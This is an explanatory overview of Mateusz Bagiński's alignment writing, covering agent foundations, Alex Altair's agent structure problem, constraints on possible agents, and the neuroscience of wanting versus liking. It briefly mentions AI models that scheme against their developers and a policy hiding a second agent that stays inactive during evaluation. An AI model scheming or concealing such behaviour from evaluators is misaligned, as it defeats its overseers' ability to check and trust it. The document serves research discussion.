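# Mateusz Bagiński's writing on agents, values and bounded AI

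## Who is Mateusz Bagiński, and what does agent foundations study?

Mateusz Bagiński writes about AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence to pursue what people actually want. He publishes on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. His main posts, from 2023 to 2025, are about what agents are, what human values consist of, and how the pursuit of a goal can go wrong. Most are in or close to a research area called agent foundations.

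Much of this work is joint, and his role varies. He wrote *"Wanting" and "liking"* (2023) alone, as a review of the neuroscience of motivation and pleasure for people who hope to use it in alignment research. He then held a long written conversation, *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'* (2023), with Nora Ammann, a researcher who had just published a series on how values change. The two followed it with *Three Types of Constraints in the Space of Agents*, on why some kinds of agent exist and others don't. In 2025 he published work done at Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk. He wrote up his colleague Justin Shovelain's ideas in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, while the ideas in *Bounded AI might be viable* are mostly Bagiński's.

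| Date | Work | Who did what |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2023 | *"Wanting" and "liking"* | Bagiński alone, as a result of AI Safety Camp 2023 |
| 15 November 2023 | *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'* | Dialogue between Ammann and Bagiński |
| 15 January 2024 | *Three Types of Constraints in the Space of Agents* | Joint with Ammann; Bagiński did most of the writing |
| 29 April 2024 | *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* | Alex Altair wrote it; Bagiński was one of six members of Altair's team |
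| 2025 | *Bounded AI might be viable* | Mostly Bagiński's ideas |
| 2025 | *Goodhart Typology* | Shovelain's ideas; Bagiński wrote the post |

His comments cover more topics than his posts. In *All of Mateusz Bagiński's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, he argues with the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes about whether making AI more useful for safety work also makes it more dangerous. On LessWrong, he has gathered evidence on whether China's leaders expect human-level AI soon. He machine-translated an essay by the science minister, Yin Hejun, and concluded that China wants to speed up AI much as it would any useful technology.

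### AI Safety Camp

Two of the works in the table came out of AI Safety Camp, which LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page describes as a non-profit initiative. The camp brings together people with different skills to collaborate on an open problem in reducing existential risk from AI. Its founders proposed it in February 2018, and its organisers announced an eleventh edition in November 2025. Recent editions run online. People apply to lead a project, and a small team works on it part-time for a few months.

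The camp's future was uncertain during Bagiński's second project. In January 2024 the organisers published a post titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp". On 29 April Linda Linsefors, whom Bagiński had thanked for feedback on his reward review, announced that the ninth edition had ended and there would be a tenth. Altair published his team's write-up the same day.

### What agent foundations asks

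Bagiński and Ammann roughly define an agent as something that behaves as if it wants the world to be a certain way and acts with some competence to make it so. This definition covers people and animals, and may also cover beehives and some AI systems. According to LessWrong's *Agency* page, the more agentic something is, the better an observer can predict its actions from its goals. The page contrasts agency with "sphexishness", which means running stored routines whether or not they are working.

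Agent foundations is research that tries to make concepts such as agent, goal and optimisation precise, mostly in the hope of aligning advanced AI. Optimisation here means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Researchers usually write such a standard as a utility function, which takes a description of a state of the world and returns a number, higher for states the agent prefers. If an agent's preferences satisfy four consistency conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$. If $u$ assigns 10 to one outcome and 0 to another, the agent will choose an even chance between them (expected value 5) over a guaranteed outcome with a value of 4.

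*Values*, a short introduction to the topic, calls the utility function an idealisation because most things one might call agents represent their values in some other way. It treats what those other ways are, and what follows from them, as an open problem.

Real agents are also part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a founding text of the field, starts by observing that traditional models of rational action put a clean boundary between agent and environment. Someone playing a video game fits such a model fairly well, since nothing in the game can alter the player's brain and the player can keep most of what matters in the game in their head. An agent that is part of the world, by contrast, needs a model of the world that fits inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against one another.

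Another puzzle in the field is how an agent's goal can survive a change in its picture of the world. Suppose an AI's goal is to maximise the amount of diamond, and its designers defined "diamond" in terms of classical physics. The AI then learns that the world runs on quantum mechanics. Unless it can find its old concept in its new picture, its goal no longer refers to anything. A further puzzle is whether there is a natural design for an agent that neither resists people correcting its goals nor tries to get them to do so.

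*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* divides work of this kind by its aim. The aim of normative work is to learn how one would build an ideal agent in principle. The essay calls this "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI", after AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. The aim of descriptive work is to understand agents that exist in the real world. Bagiński's writing is mostly descriptive, and so is the problem he worked on with Altair.

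### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher, asked on LessWrong in August 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth took up the question in 2022 as a candidate for what he calls a selection theorem, a result about what kind of thing survives a given selection process. Altair made it the subject of his camp project in the first quarter of 2024. His team was Einar Urdshals, Tyler Tracy, Jasmina Nasufi, Bagiński, Amaury Lorin and Alfred Harwood, who worked on it for a few hours a week.

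The question depends on distinguishing agent behaviour from agent structure. Something shows agent behaviour if its presence moves events away from their default course and towards some target; the narrower the target it hits, the more agentic the behaviour. Agent structure concerns its internal workings. Altair's working hypothesis is that this structure has a world-model, a planning module and a representation of values. The world-model starts out uninformed and updates as observations arrive. The planner proposes actions and uses the world-model to predict the result of each. The agent then takes the action whose predicted result it prefers, according to its values. This process resembles utility maximisation, but Altair wants the definition to include a much larger class of imperfect mechanisms that still perform well.

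The answer matters for AI because many arguments about dangerous models involve describing a type of model, such as one that schemes against its developers, and then informally estimating how many such models there are compared with harmless ones. Altair thinks this style of argument is good at identifying the central problem but eventually needs a formal version. He also hopes for something like what Claude Shannon did for information, when he derived its definition from a few intuitive axioms and so persuaded people to adopt it. Altair would be just as pleased with a disproof, because it would be worth knowing if a system with no agent structure could perform robustly well.

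### Altair's loose formalism

Altair calls the thing under study a policy, so as not to assume that it is an agent. A policy and an environment take turns. The environment has a state $s$ and emits an observation, 0 or 1; the policy has a memory $m$, updates it with the observation, and emits an action, also 0 or 1; the environment updates in its turn. One full cycle looks like this:

$$s_{next} = \Phi_{env}(s,\ act(\Phi_{\pi}(m,\ obs(s))))$$

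The policy sees only $obs(s)$, not the whole state. $\Phi_{\pi}$ updates the policy's memory, $act$ turns the new memory into an action, and $\Phi_{env}$ updates the state of the world. The policy here is outside its environment, which is the assumption that *Embedded Agency* warns about. Altair makes this assumption knowingly, because the embedded version seems substantially harder.

The next step is to run every policy in a class $POL$ in every environment in a class $ENV$, and give each policy a single score, $perf(\pi, t)$, for how well it has done across all of them by time $t$. The environments need to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops and the score depended on reaching the end, "follow the left-hand wall" would succeed every time, and nobody would want to call that rule an agent. Expected utility is the natural score, though Altair points out that a policy can do well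 on it without being a utility maximiser. The step after that is to discard every policy that scores below some threshold $r$ and ask what internal structure the remaining policies have.

Some of these policies will be look-up tables, which list every sequence of observations the policy might receive and the action to take for each. For any policy that performs well, there could be a table that behaves identically. Such a table doesn't predict or plan, so as long as tables pass the filter, high performance can't imply agent structure.

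Tables do have one weakness, which is their length. With two possible observations at each step there are $2^t$ sequences of length $t$: about a million after 20 steps, and more than $10^{30}$ after 100. One of the posts collected in *Our Writings*, a list of agent foundations work, takes up the same intuition, that a large enough table needs a longer program than one which simply computes the answers. Altair therefore adds a cap $n$ on the length of a policy's description:

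$$POL(t,r,n) = \{\pi \mid perf(\pi,t) \geq r,\ len(\pi) \leq n\}$$

For any fixed $n$, a full table won't fit under the cap if the run is long enough. If the table's behaviour has a pattern, a shorter policy that exploits the pattern may still fit, and then, as Altair puts it, the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the policy. The hope is that, in a varied enough set of environments, the best compression of good behaviour is a world-model with a planner attached. The cap alone can't ensure this, because the wall-following rule is very short and only the variety of the environments rules it out.

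Altair also considers excluding tables by requiring robustness. A finite table has no row for a situation its author did not foresee, so testing it in a larger set of environments would reveal the gaps, whereas an agent might cope with the new cases.

Two technical snags follow. If $n$ is too small, no policy performs well, so the cap has to leave room for at least one real agent. And if $r$ rises without limit while $t$ stays fixed, the filter eventually removes everything, because only $2^t$ action sequences are possible and one of them is the best. Altair therefore replaces the threshold with $\delta$, the allowed shortfall from ideal performance. He then supposes a measure $struct(\pi)$ that runs from 0, for a look-up table, to 1, for an ideal agent. The theorem he would like has the form

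$$struct(\pi) \geq 1 - \epsilon(t,\delta,n)$$

for every policy that passes the filter. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ makes this true and worthless. The interesting claim is that $\epsilon$ falls to zero as the run gets longer and performance approaches the ideal. (Altair's formula sends $\delta$ to infinity, which looks like a leftover from the version with $r$; a shortfall ought to go to zero.) With such a function in hand, one could take a machine-learning model's size, running time and performance and read off the least amount of agent structure it must contain. It is also possible that $\epsilon$ vanishes only if one of the two quantities goes to its limit while the other stays fixed, or that a whole family of policies performs perfectly with no agent structure at all.

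A gap in the filter that matters for safety came up in the discussion under the post. A policy might contain a second agent that doesn't affect performance during the first $t$ steps. The filter would miss this agent except in the limit of an infinite run.

All this is preliminary, and Altair presents it that way. $struct$ has a type (it takes a policy and returns a number between 0 and 1) but no definition, and the same is true of most of the other objects. The camp was too short for the team to find and prove a theorem, and by Altair's account they did not have a conjecture either, since a conjecture must be precise enough to be true or false. Altair wrote the post himself. He lists his teammates in random order and does not divide the credit among them, so Bagiński's contribution is unknown.

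### What other work has proved

The proofs relevant to the question concern the world-model more than the other parts of the structure. *Our Writings* includes a new version of the Good Regulator Theorem, a result from cybernetics which holds, roughly, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The new version covers a regulator that knows its environment imperfectly and tries to make some output as predictable as possible.

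Shortly before Altair's post, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They studied agents whose performance stays within a fixed distance of the best possible across a large set of changes to their environment. They proved that any such agent must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data arise, and that for optimal agents the approximation converges to the true model. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens and co-authors showed that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Better performance, or goals with more steps, require a more accurate model.

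This partly answers Garrabrant's question, though perhaps less fully than the title suggests. The 2025 proof recovers the model from the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do when given various goals. A large look-up table with the same policy would yield the same model. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but leaves open whether the agent has a separate world-model inside it, let alone a planner that uses that model or a store of values for ranking the results.

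## What limits the kinds of agents that can exist?

Altair's project aims to find what is inside an agent that performs well. *Three Types of Constraints in the Space of Agents* addresses the more basic question of why the agents around us are the way they are.

Bagiński and Ammann imagine a space in which each point is a type of agent, defined by its combination of properties. People and other animals densely fill some regions. Beehives, xenobots (tiny living machines that biologists build from frog cells) and deep-learning AI systems sparsely occupy others. Some regions are empty, either because the design would fare badly or because the circumstances that could produce it haven't arisen. Their example of the second case is artificial superintelligence. The agents we know are also a biased sample, since nearly all come from the single history of life on Earth.

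Bagiński and Ammann count as a constraint anything that makes some designs impossible or very unlikely, and they propose thinghood, natural selection and reason as the three sources of constraint. They reach this list by starting with natural selection, the obvious explanation, and looking for what it can't explain well. Selection explains much, including why *E. coli* and humans share most of their genetic code. They have a common ancestor, and changes to such delicate machinery usually do harm. But selection needs a population of stable things to select from, so it can't explain the first such population. It also seems a poor explanation of why some ways of reasoning are correct.

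### Thinghood and Markov blankets

Thinghood is whatever makes something a distinct, persistent entity that an observer can re-identify over time. Agency depends on thinghood because an observer has to recognize something as the same thing from one day to the next to judge whether it acts coherently over that time.

Bagiński and Ammann illustrate what an account of thinghood might look like with one from the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for self-organising systems developed by Karl Friston and colleagues. On this account, a thing is defined by the lack of direct connections between its internal states and the outside world. The two influence each other only through a layer of boundary states, called the Markov blanket. *Multiscale integration* gives the cell membrane as an example. Some blanket states are sensory and carry influence inwards, while others are active and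 carry it outwards. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that things with Markov blankets can assemble into a larger thing with its own.

An agent would be safest if nothing outside could touch it, but it needs food, and it needs information to find food. On this account, thinghood results from reconciling the need for isolation with the need for contact. Bagiński and Ammann add that being a thing is already a basis for inference, because it begins to narrow the ways a system could interpret what it senses.

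### Is a Markov blanket a real boundary?

Markov blankets come from statistics, where Judea Pearl introduced them in 1988. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain them with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement in the house, and movement sets off the alarm. So, sometimes, does a power surge. One can draw this as a causal diagram, a graph of variables whose arrows show which variables help determine which others. The blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects:

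$$mb(\text{movement}) = \{\text{burglar},\ \text{cat},\ \text{alarm},\ \text{surge}\}$$

Anyone who knows these four things can ignore the rest of the diagram when estimating whether something moved. For example, a phone call from a neighbour who heard the alarm adds no information. The surge belongs in the blanket because, if the alarm has gone off, learning of a surge makes movement less likely.

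Bruineberg and colleagues accept this use, which they call a "Pearl blanket". They object to the "Friston blanket", which treats a feature of the diagram as a physical boundary of an organism. Their counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a doctor's hammer or the patient's own motor command can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the motor command is the internal state, the hammer falls within the blanket because it is another cause of the same effect, as the surge was. The hammer would then be part of the patient's boundary.

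The boundary depends on how finely someone chooses to draw the diagram. Adding the tendon that the hammer actually hits, between the hammer and the neurons, removes the hammer from the blanket, but there is always a closer cause to add, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. Bruineberg and colleagues find similar choices in Friston's 2013 "primordial soup" simulation of interacting particles, which made the idea popular. Friston stipulated that the eight most densely coupled nodes were the internal states, and counted only electrochemical influences as connections, although Newtonian forces also acted on the particles.

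Defenders have answered in several ways. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two blankets are one construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and systems that change over time, and that one can treat the free energy principle as a modelling tool. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, place the readings of a blanket on a continuum from useful tool to real boundary. The tool reading is easy to accept, but it gives Bagiński and Ammann less than they need, because a limit on which agents can exist has to be a fact about agents, not just a convenient way of describing them.

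There is also a dispute about whether all the interesting things have Markov blankets. Flames and organisms have boundaries that move, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) concedes that they looked like counterexamples. It proposes a dynamic blanket that can travel with the object. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) makes the stronger claim that, as the number of dimensions grows, essentially all systems have Markov blankets in the appropriate sense. This may protect the free energy principle from such counterexamples, but if nearly every large system has a blanket, requiring one excludes almost nothing and so does little to limit which agents can exist. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses blankets in its theory of agency, but only to redescribe an organisation that already exists, and it doesn't treat having a blanket as enough to make a system an agent.

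The link from thinghood to inference has also been challenged. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) examines an argument that the internal states of a blanketed system appear to encode beliefs about the outside world, and finds that three of the argument's six steps do not hold. Later publications make a different proposal, about the most likely internal states, which the critique does not refute.

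All this is less of a problem for Bagiński and Ammann, because they offered the free energy principle only as an illustration and said that it might not be the right answer. Their basic point, that selection needs things that persist, doesn't depend on the principle. Without it, however, they have no worked-out answer to their good question about thinghood.

### Natural selection

Darwinian evolution occurs when individuals vary, some of the variation affects survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit it. Populations can be more or less Darwinian, and the post describes how much so using five dimensions that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith provisionally proposed in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*.

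| Dimension | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | Useful traits must pass to offspring, but perfect copying would bring evolution to a halt |
| Dependence on intrinsic differences | An animal may out-reproduce its rival by hunting better, or because lightning struck the rival |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | On a smooth landscape, small mutations usually make small differences to success |
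| Abundance of variation | Too little leads to inbreeding; too much makes mating impossible |
| Competition over reproduction | One individual's success may or may not come at another's expense |

The clearest cases of evolution have enough of each property but not too much. Cancer, languages and other parts of culture are marginal cases. Bagiński and Ammann see no reason in principle why selection should apply only to living things, so this constraint may also apply to cultures and technologies.

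A reader on LessWrong asked what, in mathematical terms, separates the agents that natural selection could produce from an arbitrary agent. The reader's example was Population Based Training, a DeepMind method in which many models train side by side and the weaker ones copy the stronger, with small changes. The reader expected this to produce a different range of agents from training a single model, and asked what the differences were. The reply was that evolutionary psychology already studies this, and that it wasn't clear why anyone needed the mathematics. That reply seems hasty, because evolutionary psychology explains creatures through the particular past of their species, and the reader wanted to know what selection does to agents in general, including agents with no such past. The post has no formalism for answering that question.

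### Reason

In some environments, agents that can discover complex patterns have an advantage. Such an agent can choose by planning, like the agent in Altair's working hypothesis. Once it does, Bagiński and Ammann argue, it meets constraints that don't depend on its particular environment, because the truths of reason hold whatever the physical world is like. An agent can still discover these truths through the physical world, as when someone learns arithmetic by counting stones and later does it without them.

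Their clearest example is the physicist E. T. Jaynes's derivation of probability theory. Jaynes required a measure of a statement's plausibility to use real numbers, agree qualitatively with common sense, and be consistent. Ordinary probability is the only measure that meets these requirements, so an agent that wants degrees of belief with these properties has to use it.

Another example is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose a policy in advance and keep to it even when later information makes breaking it look better. A puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker shows its appeal. A driver who can predict people's behaviour finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and will give a lift only to someone who will pay on reaching town. A traveller who decides afresh in town will have no reason left to pay, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves them behind. An updateless traveller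 gets the lift because they will keep to the policy of paying. An agent can work this out by thought alone, without experiencing such a situation, so Bagiński and Ammann count it under reason.

Bagiński and Ammann also consider the objection that this whole category consists only of types of computation that evolution selects because they are useful. They answer that every type of computation already exists in the abstract, and that evolution picks from those within reach. On their view, selection determines which computations a creature runs, but not what follows from them. This distinction seems sound, but it makes the constraint weaker than it first appears, because people constantly break the rules of probability and still exist. Reason limits an agent only to the extent that the agent tries to reason well or suffers for failing to. Bagiński and Ammann also say that no clear line separates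 reason from simpler kinds of learning, so it's hard to say where this constraint begins.

### Evolved agents, designed agents and purpose

When agents arise from matter that contains no agents, the constraints begin to apply in a fixed order. There must be persistent things before selection can act on them, and only selection can produce a creature clever enough for reason to matter. The earlier constraints keep changing after reason appears. Creatures that can reason may alter their environment or themselves, and so gain some control over their own evolution. Learned behaviour can also affect what is inherited, because where selection favours animals that can learn a skill, their descendants may eventually be born partly prepared for it.

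A designed agent doesn't have to follow this order, since an engineer can build a reasoner with no evolutionary ancestors. But the constraints still affect one another. Bagiński and Ammann point out that advanced thought requires something that maintains itself better than a bacterium does.

A commenter on the post draws a different conclusion from the same distinction. The commenter argues that every agent either evolved or has a maker, and every chain of makers leads back to something that evolved. No sane maker would intentionally build a powerful agent with goals opposed to its own, so most designed agents should serve the interests of some evolved creature. Evolutionary psychology should therefore predict them better than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. This argument depends on how reliably makers build what they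 intend. The commenter allows for mistakes, and accepts that there is no evidence yet about which ones a civilisation makes when it builds its first superintelligence, which are the mistakes that worry alignment researchers.

Bagiński and Ammann find traces of purpose that predate reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett writes of "free-floating rationales", which are reasons for a trait that exist without anyone having them in mind. A stick insect looks like a stick for a reason, although no stick insect knows it. Natural selection thus produces a weak kind of purpose. Reasoning produces a stronger kind, because the agent tries out its options and discards the worse ones in thought.

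They see some purpose even in being a thing. They say that a thing maintains itself by definition, so it benefits from modelling its surroundings and making them more predictable. This is true of a cell, which decays if it stops renewing its boundary, but less obviously true of a pebble, which persists for centuries without doing anything. If pebbles are things, being a thing isn't enough to have a purpose.

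### The kind of theory they hope for

Bagiński and Ammann take their model of success from biology. In the early 1930s Max Kleiber found that an animal's resting energy use $B$ rises more slowly than its mass $M$:

$$B \propto M^{3/4}$$

An animal with 10,000 times the mass of another needs only about 1,000 times the energy. Kleiber had expected an exponent of 2/3, or about 460 times the energy, because animals lose heat through their surface. Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist later derived the 3/4 exponent from assumptions about efficient branching networks such as blood vessels, but their derivation is still disputed. The law holds within many major groups of organisms whose cells have nuclei, but a single line fitted through all of those groups gives an exponent close to 1.

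Their favourite case is a study of bacteria by Kempes, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs in cellular composition across diverse bacteria*. Using data from many species, the study estimates how much room each component takes up in cells of different sizes. For DNA, with volumes in cubic metres, the fit is

$$V_{DNA} = 3.0 \times 10^{-17}\ V_{cell}^{\,0.21}$$

A cell with ten times the volume of another has only about 1.6 times as much DNA, so DNA takes up a larger share of smaller cells. Setting $V_{DNA}$ equal to $V_{cell}$ gives the size at which DNA would fill the whole cell, about $10^{-21}$ cubic metres, or a cube a tenth of a micrometre across.

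Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, set the upper limit on the size of bacteria. Larger bacteria grow faster, so their ribosomes have less time before each division to make the cell's proteins and to replace themselves. The number of ribosomes needed therefore rises steeply with cell size, and at a volume of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$ cubic metres they would fill the cell. Kempes and colleagues call this the "ribosome catastrophe", and in February 2026 *The selfish ribosome* still gave it as the likely limit.

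When Kempes and colleagues include the components a cell needs besides DNA, the predicted minimum volume rises to about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ cubic metres for a cell with a single membrane, close to that of the smallest bacteria on record. These bacteria lack some of the material that larger cells have. *Mycoplasma* species have no cell wall, and one of them has about half the DNA that the general trend predicts.

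The fit is worse at the upper end. Bagiński and Ammann write that real bacteria exceed the predicted range, though not by much. The largest in the study, *Thiomargarita namibiensis*, has about 3,000 times the volume at which the catastrophe should occur. Roughly 98% of it stores nutrients, and Kempes and colleagues put the rest at $1.05 \times 10^{-14}$ cubic metres, which is still about an order of magnitude over the limit. That figure may be too low, since 2% of their volume for the whole cell would be $8.4 \times 10^{-14}$ cubic metres, or some 60 times the limit. Kempes and colleagues suggest that the bacterium's environment may make it grow more slowly than expected for its size.

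So the limits describe what an ordinary bacterium can be, and exceptions have to give something up. Bagiński and Ammann therefore expect exceptions only in niches where the benefits of an extreme size outweigh the drawbacks. *How hard is it to encapsulate life?*, a paper from October 2025, varies the model's parameters to see what cells could be like if evolution had gone slightly differently. This brings the model a step closer to a theory of possible life, though it still assumes life with DNA, RNA, ribosomes and proteins.

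### Does the scheme rule out any agent yet?

Kempes and colleagues could rule out a cell of a given size because they had a quantity to measure, data on how other quantities change with it, and a point at which the requirements become impossible to meet. Bagiński and Ammann don't say which properties would serve as coordinates for a space of agents, so there is nothing yet to fit a curve to. The closest thing to an exclusion is Jaynes's result, which rules out a way of measuring plausibility rather than an agent.

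Bagiński and Ammann present the proposal as tentative. They say that they may have missed other constraints, and that forces other than constraints may matter more. They leave any formalism to future work. They also distrust the central spatial metaphor, because intuitions about ordinary space may be misleading when the "space" has a great many dimensions. They accept that the whole approach could prove fruitless.

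More basically, researchers may not agree on what belongs in the space of agents. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, argues that calling something an agent is a modelling choice people make because it helps them predict. A slime mould, which has no brain, can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it as a network of feedback loops, with each part correcting its own error, using only a minimal notion of agency. Many cognitive scientists would deny that it is an agent because it has no working memory or representation of a goal. A developmental biologist would treat it as a clear case of distributed intelligence. These models make different predictions, and Hallgren says each does well in some contexts.

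If that is right, the crowded and empty regions partly reflect the interests of whoever draws the map. Bagiński and Ammann concede a little of this in a footnote, saying that the environment humans evolved in may have influenced what we can see as an agent.

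## What are human values made of, and what would it mean for an AI to share them?

Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent contains a representation of values, along with a world-model and a planner. In people, that representation seems to have several parts, which can conflict. Bagiński's 2023 review of the neuroscience of reward sorts these parts along two dimensions. The first distinguishes what moves people to act from what feels good to them, and the second distinguishes basic reactions that need no consciousness from the desires and pleasures people are aware of.

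| | Basic | Conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "Wanting": the pull of a cue, such as the smell of food | Wanting: a goal the person could state and plan for |
| Pleasure | "Liking": automatic reactions, such as licking the lips at a sweet taste | Liking: pleasure the person feels |

The quotation marks come from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan. The broader distinction had reached Bagiński's readers long before his review. *Wanting vs Liking*, by Nesov, Byrnes and Muehlhauser, lists forum posts on it going back to 2010.

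Bagiński describes what he calls the naive view, that people want things because they like them or expect to like them. This fits most of daily life, but he gives several exceptions. Animals usually develop a sex drive before they have had sex, and humans sometimes develop one before they know what sex is. People compulsively check their phones without enjoying it. As an example of liking without wanting, he recalls the podcaster Julia Galef remarking that she really likes apples but never desires them.

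Bagiński suggests that wanting and liking may be something like the primitives of human values, though some values may not fit the scheme. He doesn't say how an AI designer should use this idea, but one consequence is that an AI that learned people's values by watching what they do would mostly learn what moves them to act. It might conclude that checking their phones is one of the things people value most. Bagiński notes that pleasure is harder than motivation to infer from behaviour, and that even inferring motivation requires assumptions about a person's biases and limits.

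### Measuring pleasure without asking

A rat can't report what it enjoys, so researchers look at its face. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar movements. Infants born with little or no cortex make them too. Since the cortex is the part of the brain that most researchers would expect conscious awareness to need, this is the main reason for thinking that "liking" can occur without it. (By consciousness Bagiński means, roughly, information being available throughout the brain. He regards the further notion of phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, as an illusion.)

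His evidence from healthy adults is weaker. People who see a happy face too briefly to notice it go on to consume more of something tasty, and those who see an angry face consume less. Bagiński takes this as a sign of unconscious "liking". But *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Terry Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites an experiment with the same design as evidence of unconscious "wanting". Drinking more could reflect either, so the result doesn't show which one the faces changed.

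### The rats and the salt lever

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson (a different Robinson) and Berridge (2013) used twelve rats to test whether an animal could suddenly desire something it had only ever found disgusting. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube in the rat's mouth delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

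The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in, and the next day presented the lever without salt water. The first time the lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active. Once their salt levels returned to normal, some of the old aversion came back.

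This is awkward for theories on which a cue's pull is just a record of past rewards. On those theories, the rats should have needed to taste the salt again, and find it pleasant, before the lever became attractive. Mike Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain recalculates the cue's value at each encounter. In their model it combines the learned value $r$ with a factor $\kappa$ for the body's present state:

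$$r + \log \kappa$$

In the rat's usual state $\kappa = 1$, so the logarithm is zero and the learned value doesn't change. If $r$ is $-2$, the salt lever becomes attractive once $\kappa$ exceeds about 7.4, because the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. The factor has to be specific to salt, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too.

Bagiński presents the experiment as a case of wanting without liking, but the rats may well have "liked" the lever as well as "wanted" it. In more than 80% of them, the lever also drew the facial reactions of "liking" towards the end of its appearances. The experiment does show that a desire can arise without any past pleasure to base it on.

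In earlier experiments, however, salt-deprived rats failed to choose actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. Mike Robinson and Berridge think the presence of a distinctive cue in front of the animal explains the difference. If so, the basic system can respond to a new need before the animal's more deliberate choices do, which is a kind of disagreement Bagiński's second dimension allows for.

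### What happens when dopamine changes

Better evidence that the two components are separate comes from changing the brain's supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists once took to be the source of pleasure. Mice barely eat or drink if they lack a working gene for one of the enzymes that make dopamine. They survive on regular doses of L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine. Between doses they drink only tiny amounts, but they still favour sugar water over plain water as strongly as normal mice do.

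In one experiment, these mice first explored a maze on caffeine, which rouses them by a route that doesn't involve dopamine. They apparently chose at random, and ate the food when they happened upon it. The next day, on L-DOPA, they chose correctly from the first trial. Even without dopamine, they had evidently learned where the food was, but they hadn't acted on it.

Growing up without dopamine might alter the brain in other ways, but this is less of a concern with rats that lose it as adults. Terry Robinson and Berridge describe adult rats that lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two key regions. The rats never sought out food, water or any other reward, yet they showed normal "liking" when sugar water entered their mouths. They could also learn to find a sweet taste disgusting.

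Raising dopamine also gives a matching result. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) reports on mice that clear dopamine too slowly, leaving more of it between their nerve cells. These mice left the start of a runway sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and headed more directly for a sweet reward. When they tasted sugar, their faces showed no extra "liking".

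Two details in Bagiński's account of these mice need correcting, though neither affects the main result. He writes that they had almost triple the normal dopamine, but according to the 2003 abstract it was 70% above normal. The error probably comes from confusing 170% *of* normal with 170% *above* normal, which would be nearly triple. He also writes that their ability to learn was unaffected, but they needed fewer trials to learn the runway task. That may be because they were keener, since a mouse that runs straight for the sugar will look like a fast learner.

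### Does the distinction hold up?

The 2024 review supports Bagiński's central claim that dopamine drives "wanting" but isn't needed for "liking", and adds evidence from people. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, rate the pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes normally even when they are apathetic about such rewards. In other studies, lowering dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a drug but not how much they said they liked it.

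The review describes cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. They showed "wanting" without a conscious desire for the cocaine or any pleasure they could report.

Terry Robinson and Berridge invented the theory they are reviewing, so an outside view is useful. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's rival theory, which treats the split between "wanting" and "liking" as only apparent. In this theory, genes or learning specify a goal, and that one specification explains both why an animal works for the goal and what it feels on reaching it. This would be simpler, since evolution would have to encode each reward only once.

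The dopamine experiments don't refute this, because a single specification could feed two circuits, and an experimenter could disable one without disabling the other. But the experiments do make it hard to believe that the circuits are the same. That difference is what matters for someone trying to infer a person's values from their behaviour, because the person can still end up pursuing things that give them no pleasure, even if evolution specified each goal only once.

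### Where "wanting" and "liking" are in the brain

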